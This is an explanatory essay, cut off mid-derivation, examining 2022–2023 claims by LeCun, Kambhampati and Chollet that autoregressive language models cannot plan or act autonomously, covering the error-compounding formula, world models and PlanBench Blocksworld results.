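# Claims that autoregressive language models cannot plan or act autonomously, and how they have fared

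## What was claimed in 2022 and 2023, and how to judge it

An autoregressive language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text so far. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a model of this kind, and so do its main competitors. In 2022 and 2023, several well-known researchers argued that such models could not plan, correct their own errors or handle tasks unlike their training data. This mattered because developers hoped to use these models to build systems that would carry out long tasks without supervision. Yann LeCun, Subbarao Kambhampati and François Chollet made the most detailed arguments for the sceptical view, each on different grounds.

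### How the models write

The small pieces are tokens: words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "put the red block on the", it might give "blue" a probability of 0.5, "yellow" 0.3 and "table" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (engineers call this sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

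P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and each later factor is the probability of a token given everything before it.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the network processes existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes on a May 2023 lecture, reports that the biggest models at the time were trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and that models ranged from 1 billion to 500 billion parameters.

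Much of the later argument depends on how little this procedure allows a model to deliberate. In a Newsweek interview excerpted in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, LeCun said that a model performs "a fixed amount of computation to produce a token". Strictly, the computation grows somewhat with the length of the text so far, but not with the difficulty of the question. *LLMs Can’t Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, makes the same point using the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No program can settle every question of this type. A program can eventually confirm every "yes", but it will run forever on some "no" cases. A language model that has to answer immediately with "yes" or "no" would take no longer on a hard case than on an easy one.

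The model also cannot change a token once it is in the text; it can only write more. *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023), a paper on ChatGPT as a policy adviser, called this being "forward-only" and suggested that it was a cause of some of the worst failures its authors had seen.

Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues, loosens both limits. Each token brings another round of computation, so a model that writes 500 tokens before answering has done far more computation than one that answers immediately. The model can also write "that step was wrong" and try something else, although the wrong step remains in the text. In 2022 and 2023, users mostly got a chain of thought by asking for one, for example by telling the model to explain its answer step by step. Kambhampati's group objected that this changes the question,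 so a success shows little about how the model would answer the original.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought that end in correct answers. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of examples to copy. Developers choose problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring attempts more probable.

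The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential version of this method in January 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, DeepSeek took an ordinary language model and rewarded it only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The model had no worked solutions to imitate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to spend longer on problems and to re-evaluate its initial approach. Its text was also hard to read and mixed languages, so for the full DeepSeek-R1 the company alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples, about 800,000 of them in one stage. Reasoning models still write one token at a time, but they are no longer trained only to predict what people have written.

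The last component is the harness, the software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. (Some engineers use the word only for the part that runs the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions a scaffold. Here it covers both.) On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops; it has no loop and no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. To repair a program, for example, a model writes a request to run the program's tests, the harness runs them and adds the error messages to the text, and the model continues from there. The model and harness together are an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the two working together. This matters for judging the critics' claims, because a good score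 may depend on both.

### Planning and autonomy

Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. This definition follows *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group. In its simplest form, a planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the possible actions, each with preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard formal language.

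Stacking blocks is the customary example. A hand can hold one block at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing lies on top of it, and it can set that block down on the table or on another block that is clear. Suppose the blue block sits on the red one, and the yellow block stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with red on top, yellow in the middle and blue at the bottom. This plan works:

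1. Unstack blue from red.
2. Put blue down on the table.
3. Pick up yellow.
4. Stack yellow on blue.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on yellow.

The difficulty lies in the order of the moves. The goal has two parts, yellow on blue and red on yellow, and a planner that takes the shortest route to either one must then undo that work to achieve the other. If it puts yellow on blue first, red is underneath both blocks. If it clears red and puts it on yellow first, yellow is no longer free to go on blue. Someone who writes a plan one step at a time and cannot revise earlier steps therefore has to consider step 6 when choosing step 1.

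A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan need not be the shortest. A small program can check validity mechanically. A program or person that does this check outside the model is an external verifier. Classical planners, which are search programs that work from a formal description of states and actions, find valid plans without a language model.

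This strict sense leaves out much of what people ordinarily call a plan. In a September 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati complained that many papers had confused general knowledge about planning with plans that someone could execute. A language model may list sensible things to do before a wedding but schedule the caterer to arrive before the hall opens. The stacking puzzle isolates this kind of interaction between steps.

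Autonomy here means carrying out a task of many steps without human help, though a person still chooses the goal. An agent that receives a bug report, works for two hours and returns a working repair has acted autonomously, even if its harness supplied the test results. Two of the critics used the word differently. When Kambhampati wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could not generate executable plans autonomously, he meant without an outside solver or a person correcting its guesses. In his November 2022 essay *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, Chollet reserved the term for artificial minds that set their own goals in an open-ended way and adapt to situations their creators did not foresee, so an agent could work alone for a week and still not meet his definition.

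### Who doubted, and how many agreed

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He argued that the chance of error compounds with every token a model generates, and that a system cannot learn how the world works from text alone.

Kambhampati is a professor at Arizona State University who studies planning, and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He concluded from tests such as PlanBench that language models retrieve approximate matches from their training data rather than working out plans.

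Chollet was a software engineer and AI researcher at Google and the creator of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. He argued that a language model is a curve fitted to a very large dataset, useful for known tasks but unable to adapt to new ones.

Some people who built the models had similar doubts. Jeremy Howard, whom *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* credits with co-inventing large language models in 2018, and who now lets them type most of his new code, thought they lacked the ability to plan. He said that models "just fail terribly" at puzzles that require backtracking, such as stacking problems, unless their training included something similar. The developer Simon Willison (2023) posted the remark on his weblog that December. A few weeks earlier, students at Cambridge had asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether making language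 models larger would lead to artificial general intelligence. "I think we need another breakthrough," Altman replied, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* reported. This question was broader than planning, and Altman's test was whether a system could discover new physics. He also allowed that the missing abilities might emerge if developers pushed the models far enough.

The one measurement of opinion in the field dates from just before ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. The sample was about 5% of the people eligible, mostly academics, and many had heard of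 the survey through Twitter, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap is large, which suggests that doubt about scaling was more common than researchers thought. Still, 57% of respondents saw recent work on large models as a significant step towards general intelligence.

### Three readings of a sceptical claim

"Language models cannot plan" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the models available in 2022 and 2023 could not plan, or that more text, parameters and computing power alone would not give models the ability. It can also mean, much more strongly, that no system producing text token by token could ever plan.

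The critics moved between these readings, sometimes within a few lines. In a post of October 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote that autoregressive models "have very limited reasoning and planning abilities", a claim about the models of the day. In the next sentence he made a claim about scale, that bigger models and more data would not fix this. In a Twitter thread on compounding errors, he made a claim of principle, that training could make the errors rarer but could never eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that were no longer autoregressive. A page called *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, roughly "autoregressive LLMs always err", preserves the thread with notes in Japanese.

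*AI And The Limits Of Language*, an essay that LeCun wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in August 2022, is harder to classify. According to the summary on its listing, a system trained on words and sentences alone "will never approximate human understanding". This amounts to a claim about scale, although "never" sounds like a claim about principle. It concerns what a system learns from, and implies that no quantity of text is enough. It leaves open what a token-by-token model might learn from images, or from trial and error.

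Chollet wrote in his essay that "Today AI has no autonomy", and a few paragraphs later predicted that existing systems, extrapolated far into the future, would still be automation. Kambhampati wrote in his column that nothing in his group's studies showed GPT-4 to be capable of planning, and that nothing in the training or use of language models suggests they can do principled reasoning at all. A reader could take his second statement as a summary of the evidence in 2023 or as a judgment about the whole design.

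The difference matters because the same words can be true on one reading and false on another. Suppose every model on sale in 2023 failed at ten-block stacking puzzles, and a later model that still writes one token at a time solves them. The sentence "language models cannot solve ten-block stacking puzzles" was then true of the 2023 models but is false as a claim of principle. Whether it was true as a claim about scale depends on why the later model succeeds. It was wrong if the developers only made the model larger, but may well have been right if they added reinforcement learning.

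The three readings need different evidence. The first can be tested only on the models of 2022 and 2023, so nothing released since can make it false. The second is hard to test because developers rarely change a model's size alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from extra computation at the time of use. The third is a claim of principle, which a single genuine counterexample would refute. To prove it, critics need an argument that covers every possible autoregressive language model, because no number of failures would be enough. A counterexample is genuine only if the model itself supplies the ability. If a verifier outside the model rejects bad plans until a good one turns up, the system as a whole has planned, but Kambhampati could fairly say that the language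 model has only guessed.

"Cannot" is also ambiguous, because sampling makes a model's output vary between attempts. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. If each attempt independently has a 75% chance of success, a model will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time and in all three about 42% of the time. The 98% figure is enough to refute the claim that the model can never do the task, but the 42% figure matters more to someone who wants to leave it working alone.

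## LeCun's argument: errors compound, and text does not teach how the world works

LeCun argued that if every token carries a small risk of error, the chance that an answer is still correct shrinks with each token, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. His objection to learning from text alone is older. It concerns what a model learns from rather than how it writes, so either argument could be wrong even if the other is right.

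### Where the formula first appeared

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the formula behind the first argument to *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper from June of that year. But LeCun's paper is mainly a design for a different kind of machine, and its case does not depend on the formula. *AI And The Limits Of Language*, an essay LeCun wrote with Browning two months later, contains no formula.

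The earliest clear statement of this argument seems to be a slide that LeCun showed at New York University on March 24, 2023, during a debate on whether language models need sensory experience to understand. *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* (NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, 2023) lists him among the speakers for "yes". In the Twitter thread that followed, he wrote that he had already claimed such models were "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", and he set out the reasoning again. The formula therefore came about nine months after the paper. LeCun had made his case for a new design without the formula, so refuting it would not refute much of that case.

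### The formula

Picture all possible answers to a question as a tree that branches at every token. Some paths through the tree are correct answers. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text off all of those paths. The text is still on a correct path after one token with probability 1 − e, after two tokens with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and after n tokens with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

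With a 1% risk of error per token, a 500-token answer (about a page) is correct about 0.7% of the time. By the same formula, if the risk per token is a small number e, the chance of a correct answer falls to 50% at about 0.69/e tokens.

| Risk per token (e) | Success at 100 tokens | Success at 500 tokens | Success at 5,000 tokens | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 | 69 tokens |
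| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% | 6,931 tokens |

LeCun accepted that training could reduce e, the risk of error at each token, but as long as e stays constant and above zero, the chance of a correct answer tends to zero as answers grow longer. Halving e only doubles the length a model can manage at the same success rate. The algebra is correct, but it applies equally to a human typist who makes uncorrectable errors at a constant rate, so the formula alone does not show a problem specific to language models.

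The table also shows that cutting e a hundredfold turns near-certain failure at 500 tokens into 95% success. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) suggests that the leading laboratories did roughly this, using more data, more computing power and further training to make e small enough for models to finish the tasks people gave them. Miranda calls this a hypothesis, and his evidence is circumstantial: people had to supervise almost every step in 2022, and long chains of actions were routine by 2026.

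### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. It also assumes that a model can never undo an error and gets only one attempt. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. He called it strong in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, and by September 2025 his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade publication PPC Land.

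The assumption that errors are independent matters because, when the risk of error varies between questions, applying the formula to the average risk underestimates how often a model succeeds. Suppose half of all questions are easy and carry no risk of error, while the other half carry a 2% risk per token, so the average risk is 1%. For 500-token answers, the formula gives a success rate of 0.7%. The actual rate would be about 50%, because the model would get every easy question right and almost every hard one wrong, and making the answers longer would not lower that figure.

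Real errors seem to cluster. In the discussion below *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* (2023), one user described a chess position to an early ChatGPT model and asked where the white rook was. The model answered wrongly nine times out of ten. When the user stopped naming the empty squares and wrote "three" instead of "3", it answered correctly six times out of ten. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the risk of error depends heavily on the question and its wording. The risk also varies between tokens, since many merely finish a word or a stock phrase. An answer that takes 20 real decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, will be right 82% of the time, however many words it uses. Miranda, citing 2023 research by Dziri and colleagues, writes that success collapses as a problem needs more steps that build on one another, which is different from needing more tokens.

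The second assumption, that errors are permanent, does most of the work. Suppose instead that a text is always in one of two states, on track or off track. At each token, a text on track goes off with probability e, and a text off track returns with probability r. In the long run the two flows must balance. If p is the probability of being on track, then:

p × e = (1 − p) × r, which gives p = r / (e + r)

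With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, p is about 95%. The probability settles at this level within about twenty tokens, after which the length of the answer no longer affects it. If repair is as rare as error (r = 0.01), p is 50%. With no repair, the model reduces to LeCun's formula. Miranda proposes fitting both versions to success rates measured at different lengths to see which one describes real systems.

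The 95% is the chance that the text is on track at a given moment, such as when the model states its final answer, not the chance that it contains no mistakes. For a mathematics problem, the final answer may be all that matters, but an agent that has deleted the wrong file cannot restore it by acknowledging the mistake. If even one error in a hundred is irreparable, the chance of success again declines exponentially, though much more slowly. With the same e and r, it falls to half after about 7,000 tokens instead of 69.

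LeCun could reply that an error the model later corrects never took the text outside the tree of correct answers. The formula then holds almost by definition. But e is no longer the rate of visible mistakes, so an observer who sees a model make one mistake per hundred tokens learns little about e.

In an informal test, Sawtell-Rickson gave Meta's Llama 3 the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model's continuation stated that this was not true and named Facebook instead. In other runs it continued with a wrong company, and telling it to expect a factual statement made it stricter. The first result shows that repair is possible, so r need not be zero, but it doesn't show how large r is. Measurements appear later, in the discussion of whether models can correct their own mistakes.

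The last assumption is that the model gets only one attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. The chance that 60 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. This helps only if there is a reliable way to pick out the right answer, since the user will have on average three correct answers and 57 wrong ones. The attempts must also be independent, because a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it every time.

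If a model retries whole answers until one is correct, the expected number of tokens still grows exponentially with answer length. With a 1% risk of error per token, a 500-token answer takes about 150 attempts on average, or some 76,000 tokens. Checking along the way takes far fewer. If a checker approves or rejects each block of 50 tokens and the model rewrites only the rejected blocks, a block passes 61% of the time and the model finishes after about 830 tokens on average. Some real checkers work like this, including Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. Miranda concludes that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier.

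### Why a mistake might lead to more mistakes

LeCun's more careful defenders argue that a model trained on human text will not repair its errors. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a summary by Razied, a forum user who agreed with LeCun. The model is trained on text that people wrote, and when it generates, it processes its own output as if people had written that too. Suppose it is analysing a chess game and writes that the queen has been captured when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has few examples of what to do next. It continues as if the capture had happened, and its output becomes even less like the text it was trained on.

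In the two-state model, r becomes very small once the text has gone wrong. At r = 0.001, the share of time on track falls from 95% to 9%. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs know this problem from behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. A driver who has watched only perfect driving has never seen how to steer back from the edge of the road. Razied thought a language model would need a collection of its own mistakes and their corrections many times larger than the internet, and doubted that anyone would ever produce one.

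Razied also tried the chess example on GPT-4. It played about two dozen legal moves as Black against the chess program Stockfish, many more than its predecessor. Then it lost track of the position and suggested three moves, all illegal. The result fits both Razied's view that errors eventually derail a game and the view that better models last longer.

Another participant answered that "inner monologue", an early name for chain of thought, had already disproved LeCun. A model can write down a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. A defender of LeCun's argument accepted this for factual errors but said it did not address the deeper problem of drift. If the model's probabilities differ from those of human writers by a small average amount per token, d (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), then a typical text of n tokens by the model is around exp(nd)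 times more probable under the model's probabilities than under human ones. With d = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 22,000.

This shows that a long text by a model becomes easy to distinguish from human writing, but not that the text becomes wrong. Two competent novelists also differ slightly in every sentence, and a statistician could eventually tell their books apart, but both books can still make sense. The reply in the essay's comments similarly argued that each step only has to follow sensibly from the text before it. The drift argument gives a reason to expect trouble where a model has had no relevant practice, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

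In the same summary, Razied also conceded that writing token by token did not cause the problem. A model trained on enough examples of its own mistakes and how to correct them would stay coherent, because it would correct small deviations before they grew. The drift argument is therefore a claim about learning by imitation. The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models changes this, because the model practises on text it has written itself, including its mistakes, and nobody has to write out the corrections by hand.

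### What text leaves out

In their essay, Browning and LeCun argued that every way of representing the world keeps some information and drops the rest. Language is good at naming separate objects and their relations, but poor at conveying an irregular shape or the movements needed to surf a wave. A musical score and a recording keep different information about a piece, and neither gives anyone the skill to play it. People understand each other's short, ambiguous sentences because they already share much experience that nobody has put into words.

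They wrote that any puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a system that learns to predict the answer must acquire some real skills, such as explaining a joke or working out a logic puzzle. But they called language models' understanding shallow, like that of a student who has picked up the professor's jargon. They thought more text would not deepen it, even if training went on until "the heat death of the universe".

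Some of the essay's evidence applied only to the models of the day. Browning and LeCun wrote that these models could explain long division but not do it, and had a memory of about a paragraph. Later models can do long division and take in whole books. The main argument does not depend on these examples, but it does not apply to models that also learn from images, and such models can be autoregressive too. LeCun (2024) wrote in his slides for a March 2024 talk at Harvard that the tokens of an autoregressive system may represent image patches or pieces of speech.

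LeCun later estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, compared with 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text for a large language model, according to PPC Land. These figures are nearly equal, and they measure raw data rather than knowledge. Most of what a child sees is almost the same as what the child saw a moment before, while a page of text may summarize years of someone's experience. The comparison does support the narrower point that children learn how objects behave without first reading large amounts of text.

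LeCun's best-known example comes from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which anyone can see will move the object too. "There is no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, according to Swell AI's *Transcript for #258*. He said that even the most powerful machine possible, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", would never learn it. A second transcript matches on these points. LeCun spoke only of "an object"; the smartphone in some retellings comes from Fridman's reply.

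This prediction was wrong. GPT-4, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, answers such questions correctly. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but models trained only on text, such as Llama 3, answer them correctly too. LeCun may have been right that few people had written the fact down, but people do write about glasses sliding off trays and coffee cups left on the roofs of cars. A system that predicts such passages well can learn a pattern that none of them states.

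The exact question is no longer a good test, however, because LeCun explained the answer as he asked it, and later models may have trained on transcripts of the interview that are now on the internet. New variations are more informative, such as whether the object moves if someone jerks the table very fast, or if the object hangs from the ceiling and only just touches the surface. Even perfect answers would not show whether the model could use the knowledge to control a robot arm. Browning and LeCun themselves distinguished explaining a concept from using it.

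### Planning with a world model

LeCun also objected that nothing in the fixed computation behind each token makes a language model generate several possible courses of action, predict where each would lead and select the best. In his view, planning consists of this search. This objection doesn't depend on the formula or the claim about text.

The 2022 paper proposes a machine that plans explicitly. Its central part is a world model, an internal representation that predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action. Another part gives each predicted state a score, which is low if the state is close to the goal. To plan, the machine tries out a sequence of actions inside the world model, adds up the scores and adjusts the actions to make the total as low as it can. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have worked this way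 since the 1960s, for example to compute the paths of rockets, but they usually wrote the predictive model by hand. LeCun wanted machines to learn it, mostly by watching.

*Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a talk LeCun gave at MIT in July 2023, stresses that this optimisation happens while the machine is in use, not during training. A harder problem can therefore receive more computation. LeCun also wanted planning at several levels. For example, someone travelling from New York to Paris first decides to fly, and only later decides how to get around the people on the pavement. An August 2022 summary of the paper lists learning these layered plans among its three main challenges, so LeCun was describing a research programme, not a working system.

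A chain of thought could in principle provide some of this search, since a model can write out an option, consider its consequences and reject it. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*, a listener's notes, says that adding a planner or a chain of thought to the model can solve the problem, but it is unclear whether this was LeCun's view or the listener's. If it was LeCun's, his objection in May 2023 was to models that answer immediately, and he allowed that models could avoid the problem by reasoning in text first.

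The component meant to learn the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A generative model asked to predict the second half of a video clip from the first would try to produce the missing frames, down to the position of every leaf on a tree. Because many futures are possible, it tends towards a blurred average of them. JEPA instead converts both halves into lists of numbers, called representations, and learns to predict the second representation from the first, which lets it drop details that nobody could predict. It could learn to give every clip the same representation, which would make its predictions perfect but useless, so additional training rules force the representations to stay varied and informative. PPC Land reports that the prediction error of V-JEPA, Meta's version for video, rises sharply when objects in a clip break the laws of physics, and that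 related systems have planned simple robot movements.

Sawtell-Rickson points out that errors compound in world models too, because any imperfect model drifts from reality as it predicts further ahead. LeCun's design limits this drift by observing the real world and replanning after every action, and by making coarser predictions about the distant future. But a language model in a harness also receives new information after it acts, and this feedback helps it for the same reason. On this point, the two kinds of system differ in how well they use what they observe.

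## Kambhampati's argument: language models retrieve plans and cannot check them

Kambhampati began with experiments, whereas LeCun argued mainly from how language models work. In the summer of 2022, Kambhampati's group gave simple planning puzzles to GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time. GPT-3 had already been "pretty spectacularly bad" in informal tests, he told The Next Web. He later argued that language models produce plans by recalling text that resembles the question, and that such a system cannot reliably check its plans either.

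### Approximate retrieval

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. Early versions counted how often each sequence of words occurred in a collection of text. Kambhampati reckons that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model.

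Kambhampati calls what language models do approximate retrieval. A model rebuilds a likely text word by word, and may blend several texts into one that nobody wrote, whereas a database returns each record exactly as it was stored. He thinks this explains both the models' creativity and their false statements. It also means that a correct plan is weak evidence that the model can plan, because the training text may have contained a solution to a similar problem. He compares this to the job interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has read lists of interview questions.

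Kambhampati's case depends on the experiments, because the comparison with n-grams does not show whether language models can plan. Almost no sequence of 3,000 words occurs twice, so a model that only counted sequences could not continue a new prompt. GPT-3.5 can, so it must generalise somehow, perhaps by blending old plans or by working out which actions are possible.

### PlanBench and the first results

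*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version of PlanBench. Its problems came from Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle used in planning research. A program generates a random problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and turns it into English using fixed templates. The prompt gives the model the rules, a solved example and the new problem. Software then translates the model's answer back into formal language and checks it, so nobody has to judge whether the plan sounds sensible.

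GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 problems. When a new problem differed from the example only in the order of its goals, so that GPT-3 could copy the example plan, it succeeded 77% of the time. When the correct answer was just the opening part of the example plan, it failed all 500 times. This fits Kambhampati's account, since GPT-3 could often repeat a plan but could not work out where to stop.

In February 2023, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues reported results on 600 problems with up to five blocks in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-3 solved 6 of them, and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, solved 41. Neither solved any problem with five blocks. BLOOM, a model with freely available weights, solved 4 of the 250 it attempted. A classical planner found the shortest plans in an average of 0.149 seconds. The group also gave 50 people one problem each, and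 39 produced a valid plan.

The group then retested InstructGPT on the problems it had solved, using a different example in the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply, which they interpreted as a sign of pattern matching. But some of that fall was to be expected, because a model that solves 7% of problems, partly by luck, will usually fail some of them on a retest.

### One puzzle under two sets of names

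To test for retrieval more directly, the group changed the names in the puzzles and left the logic alone. In the version called Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block that is on the table has the property "planet". The prompt still states every rule:

| Plain action | Mystery action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | Attack x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony | Pain x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony |
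| Put down x | Succumb x | Pain x | Province x, Planet x, Harmony | Pain x |
| Unstack x from y | Feast x from y | x Craves y, Province x, Harmony | Pain x, Province y | x Craves y, Province x, Harmony |
| Stack x on y | Overcome x from y | Pain x, Province y | x Craves y, Province x, Harmony | Pain x, Province y |

"Province" means that a block is clear, "Harmony" that the hand is empty, "Pain" that the hand is holding the block, and "Craves" that one block is on another.

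In one PlanBench problem, a red block is on a blue block and a yellow block is on an orange block, with blue and orange on the table. The goal is to have orange on red. In the Mystery version, the red, blue, orange and yellow blocks are called objects a, b, c and d. The starting facts are a Craves b, d Craves c, Planet b, Planet c, Province a, Province d and Harmony. The goal is c Craves a.

A person can solve this without knowing that it is about blocks, by working backwards. Only Overcome makes a Craves fact true, so the plan needs Overcome c from a. That action requires Province a, which already holds, and Pain c. Attack c would supply Pain c, but it requires Province c, which is missing. Feast d from c supplies Province c but removes Harmony, which Attack also requires. Succumb d restores Harmony. The plan is therefore:

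1. Feast d from c (unstack yellow from orange).
2. Succumb d (put yellow down).
3. Attack c (pick up orange).
4. Overcome c from a (stack orange on red).

A classical planner treats every name as an arbitrary label. Renaming things does not change the preconditions or effects of any action, so the planner searches the same states, connected by the same actions. The computer scientist Drew McDermott introduced puzzles disguised this way to the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the programs did not rely on knowledge of particular domains.

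The names matter a great deal for a system that retrieves. The internet contains many descriptions of people stacking and unstacking things, which provide useful fragments for the plain puzzle, but very little text in which feasting on one object makes it possible to attack another. A model that uses the rules in the prompt should solve both versions about equally well, while one that mainly recalls similar text should fail on the Mystery version.

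### GPT-4's results

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the revised version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* added it to the tests. The group also added Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and a second disguise that used random strings of letters and digits as names. With English prompts, GPT-4 produced valid plans at these rates:

| Domain | One example | No example | Chain of thought |
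|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| Logistics | 14% | 7.5% | not reported |
| Mystery, misleading names | 4% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Mystery, random names | 2% | 0% | not reported |

The paper's headline figure is that GPT-4 succeeded about 12% of the time on average. This matches the average of the first two columns, where half the entries come from disguised puzzles. GPT-4 averaged about 23% on the two undisguised domains, so the headline figure understates its performance on ordinary planning puzzles, though it was still far below the 78% that people achieved on Blocksworld.

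The drop under obfuscation is the strongest evidence for retrieval. GPT-4 did no better when the substituted names were random, which suggests that the misleading associations of words like "attack" and "feast" didn't cause the drop. The success rate also fell, though by less, when the group presented the plain puzzles in PDDL instead of English. With one example, it went from 34% to 12.5%.

To see where GPT-4's Blocksworld plans went wrong, the group also marked them more leniently. They ignored all preconditions and any fact that an action should have made false, so no step could block or undo another. About 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal, so conflicts between steps were only part of the problem.

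Newer models at first improved only on the plain puzzles. According to *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Claude 3 Opus, released by Anthropic in 2024, solved 59% of the Blocksworld problems without being shown an example, and none of the 600 disguised Mystery problems. The first large gains on the disguised puzzles came with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested in September 2024 for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*.

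The results of further training are harder to interpret. After the group trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, the model solved 122 of 600 test problems, about 20%, compared with 1% before. The group called this a limited effect. Kambhampati added that even a larger gain would not show planning, because such training only turns a planning task into a retrieval task. His theory is hard to refute if he can explain any improvement from training this way. A fairer test would be whether the trained model can also plan for taller towers than those in its training set, or solve the same puzzles under new names.

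### Why a system that retrieves gains nothing from checking

Many researchers hoped that a model could improve a poor plan by criticising it and trying again, because in ordinary computing checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. To check a 20-step plan, a program goes through the steps once and compares each action's preconditions with the current state. To find the shortest plan for stacking blocks, it may have to search many arrangements. Five blocks can form 501 sets of stacks, and ten blocks can form about 59 million.

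Kambhampati accepts this fact but denies that it helps a language model. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Checking is easier because it takes fewer steps of computation. Only a system that actually carries out those steps benefits.
2. A system that retrieves carries out neither the search nor the check. It produces the verdict "this plan is valid" in the same way as it produced the plan, by generating a likely continuation.
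3. The quality of the verdict therefore depends on how much similar text the model has learned from, and not on how hard the check is. Training text contains many correct solutions but few examples of someone correcting a faulty one.
4. So there is no reason to expect the model to judge plans better than it writes them.

A simple calculation shows what follows. Suppose a model keeps proposing plans until it accepts one. Each proposal is independently correct with probability g. The model accepts a correct plan with probability t and a faulty one with probability f. The plan it finally accepts is then correct with probability:

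P(correct) = g × t / (g × t + (1 − g) × f)

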